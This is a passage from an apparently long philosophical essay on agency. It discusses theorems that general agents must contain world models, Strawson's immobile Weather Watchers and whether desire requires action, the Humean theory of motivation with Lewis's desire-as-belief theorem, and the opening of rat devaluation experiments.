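Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. All of them failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the procedure still worked. At a depth of 50, its average error was 0.157 for agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. These agents already planned with a learned model, however. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from behaviour, but the claim that agents without an explicit model must have one too rests on the proof.

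The theorem improves on the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. The older theorem's slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But according to Richens and colleagues, it shows only that, under several strong assumptions, the regulator's policy must be deterministic. A policy that takes the same action in every state meets that requirement, yet it doesn't seem to model anything.

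Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Brooks, since it rules out general agents that don't learn a world model. It is less of a problem for the robots he built, because a robot that only wanders and avoids furniture doesn't accept new goals, let alone achieve every goal of depth 50. The theorem also allows the model to be implicit in the policy, and Brooks objected to explicit models. But it does count against a more ambitious reading of his slogan, that robots built this way could eventually do anything people can do.

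### Agents that look one step ahead

At a depth of 1, the error bound is useless because its denominator is zero. That could be a weakness of the proof, so Richens and colleagues prove a separate theorem about myopic agents, whose goals concern only the next state. The policy of an optimal myopic agent doesn't narrow down the transition probabilities, each of which could still be anything from 0 to 1.

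Suppose a lamp has two buttons that are equally likely to turn it on. An agent that wants the lamp on at the next step can press either one, and its choice is optimal whether the buttons work 1 per cent of the time or 99 per cent. If one button were better, an optimal agent would have to know which, but it still wouldn't need to know how often either works. The agent has to compare probabilities in a way that reveals their sizes only when its goals take several steps.

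Much of the behaviour of simple organisms and devices is closer to the lamp example than to the sticky door example. A thermostat that turns on the heat when the room is cold doesn't need to estimate how quickly the room will warm up. If such systems are agents, not every agent needs a world model.

### Random and partly blind agents

Real agents rarely observe everything, and many learning systems choose partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

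For policies that act at random, the failure rate has to be below one half. A robot that chose between the green and red buttons by tossing a coin could succeed at least half as often as the best policy, and we could learn nothing about the door from its choices. The bound also gets looser. For the sticky door and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.19 at depth 51 and 0.046 at depth 501.

Randomness can also help an agent with poor perception. In one of Cifuentes's examples, two states look identical but require different actions to reach the goal. A policy that always responds to the same observation with the same action will get stuck, while one that picks actions at random will eventually reach the goal. A blind machine that follows the right fixed sequence of actions would also reach it, although somebody would have to know the layout to choose that sequence.

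More surprisingly, the theorem still holds if every state looks the same. Because the goals have no deadline, a robot that can't tell where the door is can move at random, and it will eventually come across the door and push it as often as the goal requires, even 25 times. The only choice that matters is which button to press first, and the robot needs the right odds to choose well. It may then achieve the goal without any sign that it has done so.

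Such a robot takes in a goal but learns nothing from its surroundings while it runs. Its policy still contains accurate information about them, which must have come from its training or its designer. An agent can therefore have a model of the world without currently perceiving it.

The theorem depends on stating the goals in terms of the real states of the world. Cifuentes notes that if goals concern only what the agent observes, an agent to which everything looks the same can be optimal without knowing anything about the world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

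Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, obtains a different result by testing agents on what they will observe. To succeed, an agent's memory must distinguish between histories that make different observations likely. Success doesn't reveal the true transition probabilities, because different hidden worlds can produce the same observations. Nayebi's agents also need to do well only on average across the tests, a more realistic condition than a guarantee for every goal. But they need to distinguish only what the tests cover, so even a very capable agent need not model a difference that never affects whether it succeeds.

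### What the theorem leaves open

The original theorem assumes that the agent observes its environment fully, so it can't be used to show that agents need perception. Cifuentes's extension removes this assumption, but an agent can then meet the conditions without any useful observations. The case that agents need perception therefore still rests on examples like the drill, and on the fact that most environments change in ways nobody can foresee.

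It is also an open question whether an agent uses the model that an experimenter can extract from its policy. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes the model, not that the agent plans with it. For example, an agent could look up each action in a huge table that lists the right one for every combination of history and goal. An experimenter could estimate from the table that the sticky door opens with probability 0.48 or 0.52, even though no entry states that probability and the table never predicts anything. Whoever compiled the table presumably used a model, much as the engineer used her knowledge of the belt to time the drill.

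Nobody could build such a table for all possible goals, because their number grows enormously with depth. The proof, however, uses only a small set of goals for each transition, and a table for those would be far smaller. To find out whether a system uses a model, one would have to look inside it, change the part that seems to represent the door, and see whether its choices change to match. In the terms used for the thermostats, the theorem shows that the information is in the system, but not that a separate part holds it or that anything in the system makes predictions.

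The theorem also doesn't show that an agent must have goals of its own. The goal is one of the policy's inputs, like the 20 that somebody set on the electronic thermostat, and the experimenter can replace it. The extraction procedure depends on this, since it changes the goal while keeping the door and the policy the same. The robot still needs evaluation, because once it has a goal, something in it has to favour the button that is more likely to achieve that goal. But the experimenter sets the standard of success, and the same knowledge of the door would be equally useful to a robot with the opposite goal.

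## Can something that perceives and wants, but cannot act, be an agent?

In his 1994 book *Mental Reality*, the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the surface of their planet. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, and take a deep interest in the local weather. But they lack the physiology for any kind of behaviour, and Strawson adds that they "are not even disposed to behave in any way". A Weather Watcher can see clouds gathering and want the sky to clear, but it can't do anything about it.

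Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker discuss the Weather Watchers in a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017). As they describe the case, the Weather Watchers can't perform mental acts either. Thoughts and images occur to them, but they can't call one up on purpose. They also know they can't influence the weather.

### What the Weather Watchers are meant to prove

Strawson argues against the theory that wanting something consists in being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. His argument depends on three premises: that the Weather Watchers are possible, that they want certain kinds of weather, and that they have no disposition to act. If all three are true, a being can have a desire without any disposition to act, so the desire can't consist in the disposition. Human desires usually lead to action, but if Strawson is right, this is a feature of humans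 that isn't essential to desire.

If Strawson is right, evaluation can also exist without action. A Weather Watcher could prefer sunshine to rain even though this preference never determined anything it did. Defining an evaluative component as something that helps determine what a system does would then capture only the evaluation found in things that act. Under that definition, the Weather Watchers have no evaluative component, because they do nothing.

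A being that can move might also have desires it cannot act on. The philosopher David Lewis imagined a madman whose pain feels like ours but has very different causes and effects. In the version Smithies gives in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, the man holds his hand over a flame, feels the pain we would feel and finds it just as unpleasant, but he is wired so that displeasure drives him to keep his hand there. If wanting is a disposition to act, he wants the pain to continue. Smithies finds it more plausible that he wants it to stop and that his wiring prevents him from acting on this desire.

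### What would make these states desires?

Functionalists hold that a mental state's causes and effects make it the kind of state it is. They can reply that Strawson calls the Weather Watchers' states desires without describing anything that makes them desires. In *Mind and Behavior*, McGinn sets out the intuition behind this reply, that no belief could function just as a desire does, because the way a state operates seems to be part of its essence. We can often tell whether a person's state about sunshine is a desire or an expectation from what she does when it rains. The shopping-list test is less useful for a Weather Watcher, since it can't act on the weather when the weather and its state disagree. The state may persist despite the rain, as a desire would, but a stubborn false belief would persist too.

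But desires have effects besides action. Roughley points out in *Wanting and Affect* that people who want something also tend to notice whatever bears on it, fantasise about it, and feel pleased or disappointed by what happens. A Weather Watcher that wanted sunshine could be quick to notice a gap in the clouds and feel let down when it closed. One that merely expected sunshine would be surprised by rain but not disappointed. Functionalists who count these effects can accept that the Weather Watchers have desires, unless they also insist that desire requires action.

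Some philosophers define a desire as a state whose function is to produce action, even if it never succeeds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If such functions come from evolution, the answer could depend on the Weather Watchers' ancestry. If their ancestors moved about and the states in question once drove that movement, the states might still have that function, just as a blind eye is still for seeing. If no ancestor ever moved, the states would never have had that function.

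Strawson thinks feeling makes these states desires. In his view, desire is linked more closely to being pleased if something comes about, and unhappy if it does not, than to behaviour. Smithies defends a revised version, on which wanting sunshine means being disposed to take pleasure in imagining it. He adds that if the Weather Watchers came to believe that prayer brings sunshine, they would have a reason to pray, even though nothing would move them to.

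Roughley agrees with Strawson that wanting isn't a disposition to act, but sees no reason to think it requires feeling either. If we can imagine the Weather Watchers without any motivation, we can also imagine them without pleasure or displeasure. On Roughley's account, wanting something means setting a standard, an attitude one could express by saying "Let it be the case that...". Cleaners who say they want to empty an office bin needn't look forward to emptying it or suffer while it is full. They have accepted a standard that came with the job. This leaves open whether a being without feelings could evaluate, but on both accounts wanting doesn't require action.

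### Dispositions that can never show

Döring and Eker reject a different premise. They think the Weather Watchers do have dispositions to act, but these never have a chance to show.

Wall (2009), in *Are there passive desires?*, argues that desires which seem to leave a person nothing to do are not counterexamples to the dispositional theory, which holds that desires dispose people to bring about what they want. For example, an applicant might want a committee to choose her without any intervention on her part, so trying to bring this about would seem to defeat the desire. Döring and Eker explain how the theory can handle this case. The desire disposes the applicant not to lobby the committee, and if she learned that a well-connected uncle was about to make some phone calls, she would ask him not to.

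Döring and Eker need a stranger disposition for the Weather Watchers. In their example, a Weather Watcher called Wendy strongly favours snow and dislikes rain. If Wendy thought that imagining snow would bring snow, and if she could make herself imagine things, she would imagine snow. The same claim about rain seems false. Döring and Eker assume that Wendy cannot possibly make herself imagine anything, so the standard logic of such "if" statements makes both claims trivially true. They reject that logic for impossible cases. They think the two claims differ because of how Wendy is now, and that she already has an inclination to bring about snow.

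Strawson anticipated this kind of reply and held that the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition can't include turning that thing into an agent. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, illustrates why with a disposition to applaud at the end of *Tristan and Isolde*. A pile of the chemicals that make up his body would applaud too if someone first organised them into a person like him, but the pile has no disposition to applaud.

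The claim about Wendy seems to break Strawson's rule, since it requires supposing that she can do something. She differs from the chemicals because something in her already favours snow. But this could be a disposition to act, or a desire that would give her such a disposition if she became an agent. Wendy would imagine snow in either case, so we can't tell from the example which it is.

Döring and Eker also conclude that the Weather Watchers have wishes rather than desires, because they think nobody can desire something while certain that nothing she could do would help bring it about. This makes little difference to whether the Weather Watchers evaluate, since someone who wishes for snow, like someone who desires it, ranks snow above rain.

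### Whimsical desires

Milligan looks to ordinary people for examples of desires without dispositions to act. Someone can want the sun to shine on a date in the remote future, or want the universe to have a certain basic make-up, while knowing that nothing she does will affect it. Being helpless doesn't make a desire less real. A bereaved person's desire to have someone back, for example, isn't whimsical. But grief does dispose people to act, although not in ways that could bring the person back. Whimsical desires, such as those about the sun and the universe, are better examples of desire without any disposition to act, but an opponent can dismiss them as idle speculation.

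Milligan answers that a whimsical desire can have a "borrowed seriousness". Suppose a close friend writes a paper arguing that a strange substance on a distant planet is H2O. You want your friend to be right, so if you understand the paper, you want the substance to be H2O, even though you have no other interest in it. The desire is sincere because it comes from your concern for your friend, but you are not disposed to do anything about the substance.

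Someone could object that you would act if you came to believe that some action would help. Milligan replies that the trigger for a disposition also can't include a change in a person's beliefs about what is desirable or what would bring it about. Without this limit, he argues, we could say that Gandhi had a disposition towards mass murder, since he would have tried it if he had come to think it desirable.

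The Gandhi example gives a good reason to exclude changes in what a person finds desirable, but a weaker reason to exclude changes in beliefs about means. A thirsty walker who doesn't know about the spring behind the next wall would drink from it if she found out, and it seems natural to say that she is already disposed to. Milligan would have to say that she is disposed only to acquire that disposition. He acknowledges that some commentators on Strawson consider this distinction a quibble.

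His example also concerns one desire in a person who acts on many others. A functionalist can count it as a desire because it resembles the ones that do produce action. The Weather Watchers have no desires that produce action, so a functionalist has less reason to count any of their states as desires.

### Paralysis and mental action

Milligan regards a fully paralysed person, who sees and wants things but can't move, as an incapacitated agent rather than a real Weather Watcher. Part of her frustration, Milligan thinks, comes from having dispositions that don't lead to action. She can try to lift her arm and fail, whereas a Weather Watcher can't try. If a surgeon repaired her nerves, she could start doing what she had planned, but a Weather Watcher that grew legs would stay where it was unless it also gained the ability to use them on purpose.

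Döring and Eker distinguish an inclination to act from a capacity to act. They accept that a being might have an inclination it could never show, but they doubt it could have a capacity it could never show. Very roughly, being capable of something means being disposed to do it when one tries, so a being that could never try would have no capacity to act. So even if Wendy is inclined to bring about snow, she lacks the capacity to act that makes something an agent.

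By the same standard, the paralysed person has lost the capacity to lift her arm. But she can still multiply 17 by 6, plan a letter, decide who should inherit her house, or turn her attention from an itch to the radio. These look like actions, since she does them on purpose and for reasons. She also guides them in Frankfurt's sense, because if she loses her place while multiplying, she goes back and corrects herself.

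Strawson later argued that much less of our mental life is action than we suppose. According to *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* (Seli, 2017), his main reason is that we don't intentionally control the results of our thinking, such as decisions, judgments and creative ideas. He accepts only volition and preparing the mind to receive thoughts as mental actions. For instance, someone trying to remember a name can put the question to herself and wait, but she can't produce the name at will. On this view, the paralysed woman's decision about her house comes to her in much the same way. She still acts when she sets her mind to the question, which a Weather Watcher can't do.

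Whether mental action is enough for agency depends on what kind of action agency requires. Mental arithmetic is enough if an agent only has to do things intentionally, but not if it has to affect its surroundings, because a person who does a sum in her head changes nothing outside herself. Acting intentionally seems the better test of who is an agent. If agents had to affect their surroundings, a person who became paralysed would stop being an agent until her nerves healed, even if she had been making plans the whole time. Effects on the surroundings matter more for judging how much an agent can change.

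### Subjects that are not agents

The Weather Watchers fail both versions of the requirement, so most definitions exclude them. Dennett would have no reason to think they even have beliefs and desires, because they have no behaviour for him to predict.

Weather Watchers could still be subjects, with a point of view and interests that events can serve or harm. Suppose engineers plan to divert the rain from a plain full of Weather Watchers who love rain and are miserable in a drought. Doing so would make the Weather Watchers' lives worse, which gives the engineers a reason to reconsider, even though no Weather Watcher could protest, bargain or resist. A bacterium may be the reverse case, since it is an agent by Barandiaran and colleagues' definition but need not have a point of view.

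### How little output is enough?

Suppose the paralysed woman regains control of one eyelid. If a blink means yes, she can answer questions. Five chances to blink or not give 32 combinations, enough for the alphabet, so she can dictate a will or dismiss her lawyer. She would score low on Dung's dimension of efficacy, because she depends on other people to carry out her wishes, but she is clearly acting. When a puff of air makes her blink, her eyelid moves just as far, but she is not acting, because she is no longer blinking for a reason.

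Answering a question can be an action too, even for a being or machine that can do nothing else. Imagine that each Weather Watcher has a lamp that lights up whenever it wants rain, and that a rainmaker on a nearby hill responds to the lamps. The Weather Watchers' desires now affect the weather, and anyone who counts a thermostat's switch as an action component should count the lamp as well. But the lamp, like a blush, comes on whether or not the Weather Watcher means it to. If a Weather Watcher could light its lamp on purpose, or keep it dark because its neighbour preferred sunshine, it would be answering the rainmaker, and it would be an agent.

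## Why would an agent need evaluation on top of belief?

A Weather Watcher wants things but can't act. The opposite case is a being that can act and knows a great deal, but finds no outcome better or worse than any other. If it stands at a crossroads and knows that the left road leads to the sea and the right road to the mountains, why would it take either?

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that knowledge alone would never move an agent to act. "Reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions," he wrote, and his passions include calm preferences as well as strong emotions. The modern Humean theory of motivation claims that action always requires a desire, usually together with a belief about how to satisfy it. It also claims that beliefs and desires are "distinct existences", so having a belief never guarantees having a desire. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise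 of Humean Nature*, finds this intuitive because two people with the same beliefs may act very differently. For example, two guests may both know there are oysters on the table, but only one takes any.

One can accept the claim about action without accepting the claim about distinct existences. If believing that a walk would do you good always brought a desire to walk with it, every walk would still involve a desire, but the desire would not be separate from the belief. The claim about action implies that something must fill the role of evaluation, and the claim about distinct existences adds that belief can't fill it.

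Some Humeans consider the theory a conceptual truth that covers every possible agent. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, defends it only as a truth about human beings and doubts that it is necessary. If Sinhababu is right, the facts of human psychology could confirm the theory without showing that other kinds of agent need desires.

### Smith's argument from direction of fit

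Michael Smith's argument, which Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, states briefly, is more ambitious, because it rests on what a motive is. It concerns motivating reasons, the psychological states that explain why someone acted, and not normative reasons, which would justify the action. A man who wants a gin and tonic may drink from a glass that, unknown to him, contains gin and petrol. He has a motivating reason to drink, but no normative reason. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

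- Having a motivating reason involves having a goal.
- Having a goal is being in a state that the world must fit.
- Being in a state that the world must fit is desiring.
- So having a motivating reason involves having a desire.

The man lifts the glass in order to drink gin and tonic, and without that goal we could not explain the movement as something he did for a purpose. If the glass turns out to be empty, he has grounds to fill it, not to give up the goal, whereas he would have to give up a belief that it was full. Smith concludes that beliefs are the wrong kind of state to contain a goal. (He rejects as incoherent a state with both directions of fit towards the same thing.)

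Gibbons (2009), in *You Gotta Do What You Gotta Do*, objects to the phrase "must fit". In Anscombe's story of the shopper and the detective, a mismatch is not always the shopper's fault. If the list includes tackle for catching sharks and the man is shopping in Oxford, the mistake is in the list. And when someone wants rain and the sky stays clear, nothing is wrong with the weather. Persisting in a modified form doesn't distinguish frustrated desires from mistaken beliefs either. A person who can't eat soon may want to eat fairly soon instead, and a person who mistakenly believed that a friend was at home may likewise come to believe that she will be home soon.

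An argument for the Humean theory can't instead use the premise that desires, but not beliefs, dispose people to act, because, as Gibbons points out, that is simply the Humean theory.

His objection does not challenge the first premise. If acting for a reason involves having a goal, an agent that acts for reasons has an evaluative component. But Smith has not shown that a goal must be a desire rather than some kind of belief.

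### Does the desire do any work?

In 1970 Thomas Nagel conceded that everyone who acts on purpose has a desire, but denied that the desire must be what moves them to act. Philippa Foot, who endorsed his argument, gave the example of a man who goes shopping today because he will otherwise be hungry tomorrow. The man wants to avoid being hungry, but according to Nagel (in a passage Pigden quotes in *A Niggle at Nagel*), this follows from the fact that the thought of tomorrow moves him. The desire is a logical condition of his being moved and need not be a cause of it. John McDowell took up the argument in 1978, holding that a person's awareness of the facts can be enough to show the favourable light in which he saw the action, and that the desire is not "an independent extra component" of his reason.

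Pigden replies that Nagel could at most defeat one rather silly argument for the Humean theory, namely that because we can always attribute a desire, one must be at work. Even if that argument fails, a desire may still be at work. And Pigden thinks Nagel hasn't defeated even this argument, because he could do so only if "want" were not a causal word. If someone has sunburn, it follows that she has been in the sun, but the sun still caused the burn, because "sunburn" means a burn caused by the sun. Pigden holds that "want" is a causal word too. If he is right, when we infer that the shopper wants to avoid hunger, we infer that something in him helped to send him to the shop.

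Smith concedes more to Nagel. Someone who believes that it is Tuesday and that the museum closes on Tuesdays will conclude that the museum is closed. Her earlier beliefs explain the new one, but they are not her motives for holding it. Similarly, a belief about tomorrow could lead a rational person to want to go shopping without being a motive itself. Beliefs could then be the source of desires, but a belief would still lead to action only through a desire.

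Sinhababu's version of the Humean theory rules this out, because it adds that reasoning can change a person's desires only if it starts from a desire. Observing that desires precede actions will not settle the matter, because many opponents of Hume accept this, as May (2012) notes in *Moral judgment and motivation*. For May, the crucial question is whether desires must also precede beliefs about what one ought to do.

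McDowell's argument is appealing partly because people rarely think about their own desires when they act. Someone who stops to help a stranger thinks about the stranger. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) replies that she attends to the stranger's need, while her desire to help stays in the background and explains why that need moves her. He adds that animals and other agents that don't deliberate have no such considerations in the foreground, so only the background states can explain what they do.

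Neither Nagel nor McDowell describes an agent without evaluation. Nagel's shopper treats being fed tomorrow as better than being hungry, and McDowell's "favourable light" is an evaluation even if it is part of how the person sees the facts. Nagel and McDowell disagree with the Humeans about what fills the role of evaluation.

### Thirst and the vending machine

Nagel also argued that desire and belief explain less than they seem to. A thirsty person may know that putting a coin in a slot will produce a drink, but that leaves open how her knowledge and thirst combine to make her do it. Christine Korsgaard developed this argument by imagining a being that could work out the means to its ends yet feel no motivation to take them. Both concluded that a rational agent takes the means because she recognises that reason requires it, which would add a source of motivation besides desire.

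Finlay replies in *Motivation to the Means* that there is no gap between wanting an end and being motivated towards the means. Wanting a drink partly consists in being motivated towards whatever one believes will get it, so Korsgaard's being would not really want the ends it reasons about. Similarly, the electronic thermostat's stored value of 20 was a target only together with the rule that used it.

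### Sinhababu's defence

Critics suspect that Humeans define desire too broadly. If "desire" means any state that leads to action when combined with a belief about means, it is unsurprising that every action involves one. Sinhababu responds that desire also has other effects we can check for, including effects on attention and feeling like those that might show that a Weather Watcher wants sunshine. A positive desire, such as for a good meal, leads to delight or disappointment, while an aversion, such as to missing a flight, leads to relief or anxiety.

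Vivid images also strengthen desire. Sinhababu takes an example from Hume, in which the Athenian leader Themistocles secretly planned to burn the ships of the other Greek states. The Athenians heard only that the plan was very advantageous but unjust, and they unanimously voted against it. If they had pictured the burning ships and the raids to follow, they might have decided otherwise.

This makes the theory testable in cases that seem to count against it, such as acting from a sense of obligation. If the Humeans are right, a person who does her duty should also have the feelings that go with desire or aversion, and Sinhababu accepts that their absence would be a reason to reject the theory. But requiring these feelings means the theory applies to fewer creatures. A creature could reliably seek food without feeling delight or relief. It would not have desires of Sinhababu's kind, but it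 would still act as it did because it treated getting food as better than not getting it.

In *What the Humean Theory of Motivation Gets Wrong*, Arruda (2019) attacks the assumption that desires can motivate because they have an essential feature, such as their direction of fit, that beliefs must lack. Arruda argues that when Humeans try to deal with apparent counterexamples, they end up granting that desires have their motivating features only contingently. This makes it harder to see why a belief could never have such features.

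### The selection argument

A simpler argument for evaluation that doesn't depend on the details of human psychology is that a complete description of what each action would bring about does not rank the actions. Lewis wrote in *Desire as belief* (1988) that without desires "we would never be moved more to do one thing than another".

Suppose three beings agree that the left-hand road at the crossroads reaches the sea with probability 0.9 and the right-hand road with probability 0.2. The first, a traveller who gives the sea a value of 1 and everywhere else 0, scores left at 0.9 and right at 0.2, so she goes left. The second, a traveller who hates the sea, gives it −1 and everywhere else 0. He scores left at −0.9 and right at −0.2, so he goes right. The third gives every place a value of 0, so it scores both roads at 0 and prefers neither.

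More information wouldn't help the indifferent being choose. It could learn that the sea is warm, that most travellers prefer it, or even that it would feel pleasure on the beach. Each fact would give it a reason to go left only if it already favoured warmth, popularity or pleasure. It could toss a coin, but then nothing about the two destinations would explain which road it took.

The strongest reply is that an agent can select an action without ranking outcomes. The being might have a disposition to turn left at crossroads, like a person with a fixed habit. This disposition determines which way it goes but doesn't make it value the sea above the mountains. A Humean could call the disposition a desire to turn left, but only in the weak sense of "desire" that made the theory trivial.

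This reply shows that a being could act without evaluation. But such a being makes no use of its knowledge of where the roads lead. It would still turn left if it learned that the left-hand road now ended in a ravine. Its knowledge could affect its choice only if its disposition varied with the predicted outcomes, as a disposition to take whichever road leads to the sea would. Reaching the sea would then count for more than not reaching it in determining what the being did, and that is an evaluative component, though it needn't be a separate desire or involve any feeling. So the selection argument applies to agents that use predictions to choose between actions, but not to simple reflexes.

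On a stricter notion of evaluation, more dispositions would count as producing action without evaluation. May discusses a man who turns on radios although he sees nothing good in doing so. On May's account, the man's mental states don't rationalise his act, because they reveal nothing he found favourable about it. If evaluating requires seeing something as good, he acts without evaluating. But if he would look for another switch when the first one didn't work, his disposition would be aimed at the outcome of radios being on. He would then have an evaluative component in the wider sense, even if that outcome is pointless.

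Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, suggests that belief itself disposes a person to act. In one example, Margot supposedly believes that flatback turtles are endangered, but she shakes her head when a colleague asks if she knew this. She has no wish to deceive anyone, and nothing she then reads on the subject surprises her. Bromwich finds it hard to make sense of the idea that Margot has the belief at all, and concludes that every belief disposes a person to act as if it were true.

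But what counts as acting as if something were true seems to depend on what the person wants. A skater who believes the ice is thin stays off it, but someone with the same belief who wants to fall in walks onto it. Margot's answer is odd because we assume she has the ordinary aim of answering honestly.

### Could a belief about what is good do the ranking?

The being at the crossroads might also believe that the sea is better than the mountains. Its beliefs would then include a ranking of the outcomes, and it might seem to need nothing more. Gibbons defends a view close to this. Taking an umbrella because you believe it's raining is reasonable only given other states of mind, such as wanting to stay dry. But he argues that taking one because you believe you ought to can be reasonable without any desire.

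Smith objects that depression can remove a person's motivation to do what she thinks is worth doing while leaving that view intact. Bromwich replies that Smith assumes this without evidence. In many studies, depressed people also think irrationally and see themselves, their surroundings and their future too negatively. Someone who says while depressed that she ought to ring a friend may not fully believe it. This weakens Smith's example, but anyone defending a necessary link between belief and motivation would have to explain every such case this way.

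Perverse people are a harder case because, as Smith points out, they may be moved by the very considerations that they think count against an action. A perverse traveller could believe that the sea is better than the mountains and head for the mountains for that reason. An ordinary traveller could share her belief and head for the sea, just as two thermostats can both store 20 while one has its rule reversed. A belief about what is good can therefore be part of an evaluative component, but only if the agent also tends to pursue what it believes to be good.

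### Lewis's theorem

Lewis argued that even a perfectly rational agent's desires are not just its beliefs about what is good. He stated the contrary view, the "desire-as-belief" thesis, in terms of decision theory and proved that it leads to a contradiction.

Decision theory describes a rational agent with two functions. C(A) is her credence in a proposition A, a number from 0 to 1 for how confident she is that A is true. V(A) is how much she desires that A be true, which we can also put on a scale from 0 to 1. Let G be the proposition that A is good. The thesis is that

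V(A) = C(G)

in every rational state of mind. As Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, emphasise, G has to be the same proposition throughout, whatever the agent comes to believe.

The proof relies on the fact that learning A is true never changes V(A). Suppose A is the proposition that there will be a picnic on Sunday. A sunny picnic has a value of 0.9 and a rainy one 0.1, and the agent thinks that if there is a picnic, the chance of sun is 0.75. Then V(A) is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If she learns that the picnic will definitely take place, V(A) is still 0.7, because her calculation already assumed that it would.

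Her credence in G can change, however. After she learns A, it becomes C(G | A), her earlier credence in G given A. If the thesis holds both before and after she learns A, then

C(G | A) = V(A) = C(G).

So A and G must be independent, which means that learning there will be a picnic can't change her confidence that a picnic would be good.

The agent might start out in such a state, but learning something else can end it. Suppose she has a credence of 1/2 in each of A and G and treats them as independent. A reliable friend then tells her that at least one of them is true.

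| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Picnic, and it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Picnic, but it would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No picnic, though it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No picnic, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Her credence in G is now 2/3, since G is true in two of the three remaining possibilities. Her credence in G given that there is a picnic is still 1/2. According to the thesis, V(A) is now 2/3 and would fall to 1/2 if she learned that the picnic was going ahead. But learning A can't change V(A), so the thesis is false.

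Allowing desire and belief to match only roughly doesn't avoid the problem, because the gap can be large. If the friend had instead ruled out a good picnic, her credence in G would be 1/3 overall and 0 given A. The thesis survives only in trivial cases. According to *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (Arló Costa, Collins and Levi, 1995), these are cases where the agent has already made up her mind or doesn't care.

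### Ways out of the theorem

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, agree with Lewis that three claims can't all be true: that desire for A always matches the belief that A is good, that learning A never changes the desire for it, and that A's being true is sometimes correlated with A's being good. Humeans reject the first claim. Bradley and List think others can reasonably reject one of the other two instead.

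Correlations can't arise if the agent's beliefs about facts are independent of her beliefs about values and she learns only facts. Bradley and List show that, under these conditions, a version of the thesis restricted to factual propositions is consistent. The friend's remark about the picnic mixes fact and value, so the second condition rules it out. Learning only facts is a severe restriction, though, because people often learn things that mix the two, such as that a club organises picnics only when they are worth having.

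Bradley and List doubt that desires should stay fixed when there is a correlation. Imagine a decathlete who is bad at sprinting and good at the high jump. She would prefer athletic merit to depend more on jumping. If she learned that she was going to sprint well, she might prefer the opposite. That change would violate an assumption that the decision theorists Richard Jeffrey and James Joyce also make, as Stefánsson points out in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*.

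Causal decision theory offers another way to give up the assumption that learning A leaves the value of A unchanged. Suppose you think there is a 0.1 chance of treasure under a tree, and that digging there is worth 1 if there is treasure and 0 otherwise. Your friend may know more than you, so if you saw her digging there, you would raise the chance to 0.6. Lewis's calculation uses the chance of treasure given that she digs, so the value of her digging is 0.6 both before and after you see her. The causal calculation considers only what digging would bring about. Since digging doesn't put treasure in the ground, its value is 0.1 before you see her and 0.6 afterwards. Learning A can therefore change the value of A, and Lewis's proof fails. *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (Byrne and Hájek 1997) proposes this response, and also suggests that Lewis's result may apply only to unrealistically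 ideal agents.

In *Counterfactual desire as belief*, Williams (2010) argues that the thesis faces a similar problem under causal decision theory. For agents who know the objective chances, causal versions of the thesis require the chance of G to be independent of A, and an example like the picnic violates this condition too. One formulation of causal decision theory blocks the new proof, but Williams objects to that formulation for other reasons.

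Another option is to weaken the match so that V(A) equals the credence in G given A. In the picnic example, this credence is 1/2 after the friend's remark and stays at 1/2 if the agent then learns there will be a picnic. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, defends a related view, that a rational person desires something to the extent of its expected goodness, and thinks both Humeans and their opponents should accept it. As Williams explains it, this view makes desire match beliefs about the goodness of complete outcomes, such as everything that would follow from a donation. But we would also like the simple belief that donating is good to motivate a person. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, shows that even Broome's view, combined with three other reasonable conditions, holds only in trivial cases.

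Hájek and Pettit instead let "A is good" express different propositions as the agent's state of mind changes, much as "it is raining here" does when she travels. The proof then fails, because it assumes that the sentence always expresses the same proposition, G. Lewis thought this avoided the proof too easily, since goodness of this kind would not be objective. Hájek and Pettit answer that Hume's opponents only had to defend a necessary connection between beliefs and desires, not objective goodness.

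The theorem is thus a strong result against a precise thesis. It doesn't apply to the claim that beliefs about what is good can produce desires, or lead to action without them, which is all that Nagel, McDowell and Gibbons need. Even if Lewis had found the thesis consistent, that wouldn't have shown that an agent can do without evaluation. The agent would still have needed V to choose between a picnic and a day at home, and her beliefs about what is good would have supplied it. Williams notes that decision theory itself doesn't determine whether a belief or something else plays the part of V.

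## Do animals and people ever act without evaluating?

A being that always turned left at crossroads, even when it knew the road ended in a ravine, would act without evaluating the outcome. Psychologists can test whether real animals do this. They teach an animal that an action produces an outcome, make that outcome worthless to the animal, and see whether it keeps performing the action.

### The devaluation test

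*A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) describes an early success with this test, reported by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, either sugar or grain. Pellets of the other kind arrived from time to time whatever the rats did. The experimenters then took the lever away, let the rats eat one kind of pellet and made them ill afterwards, until the rats refused to eat that kind at all. Finally, the experimenters put the lever back, which no longer delivered food, and counted how often the rats pressed it.

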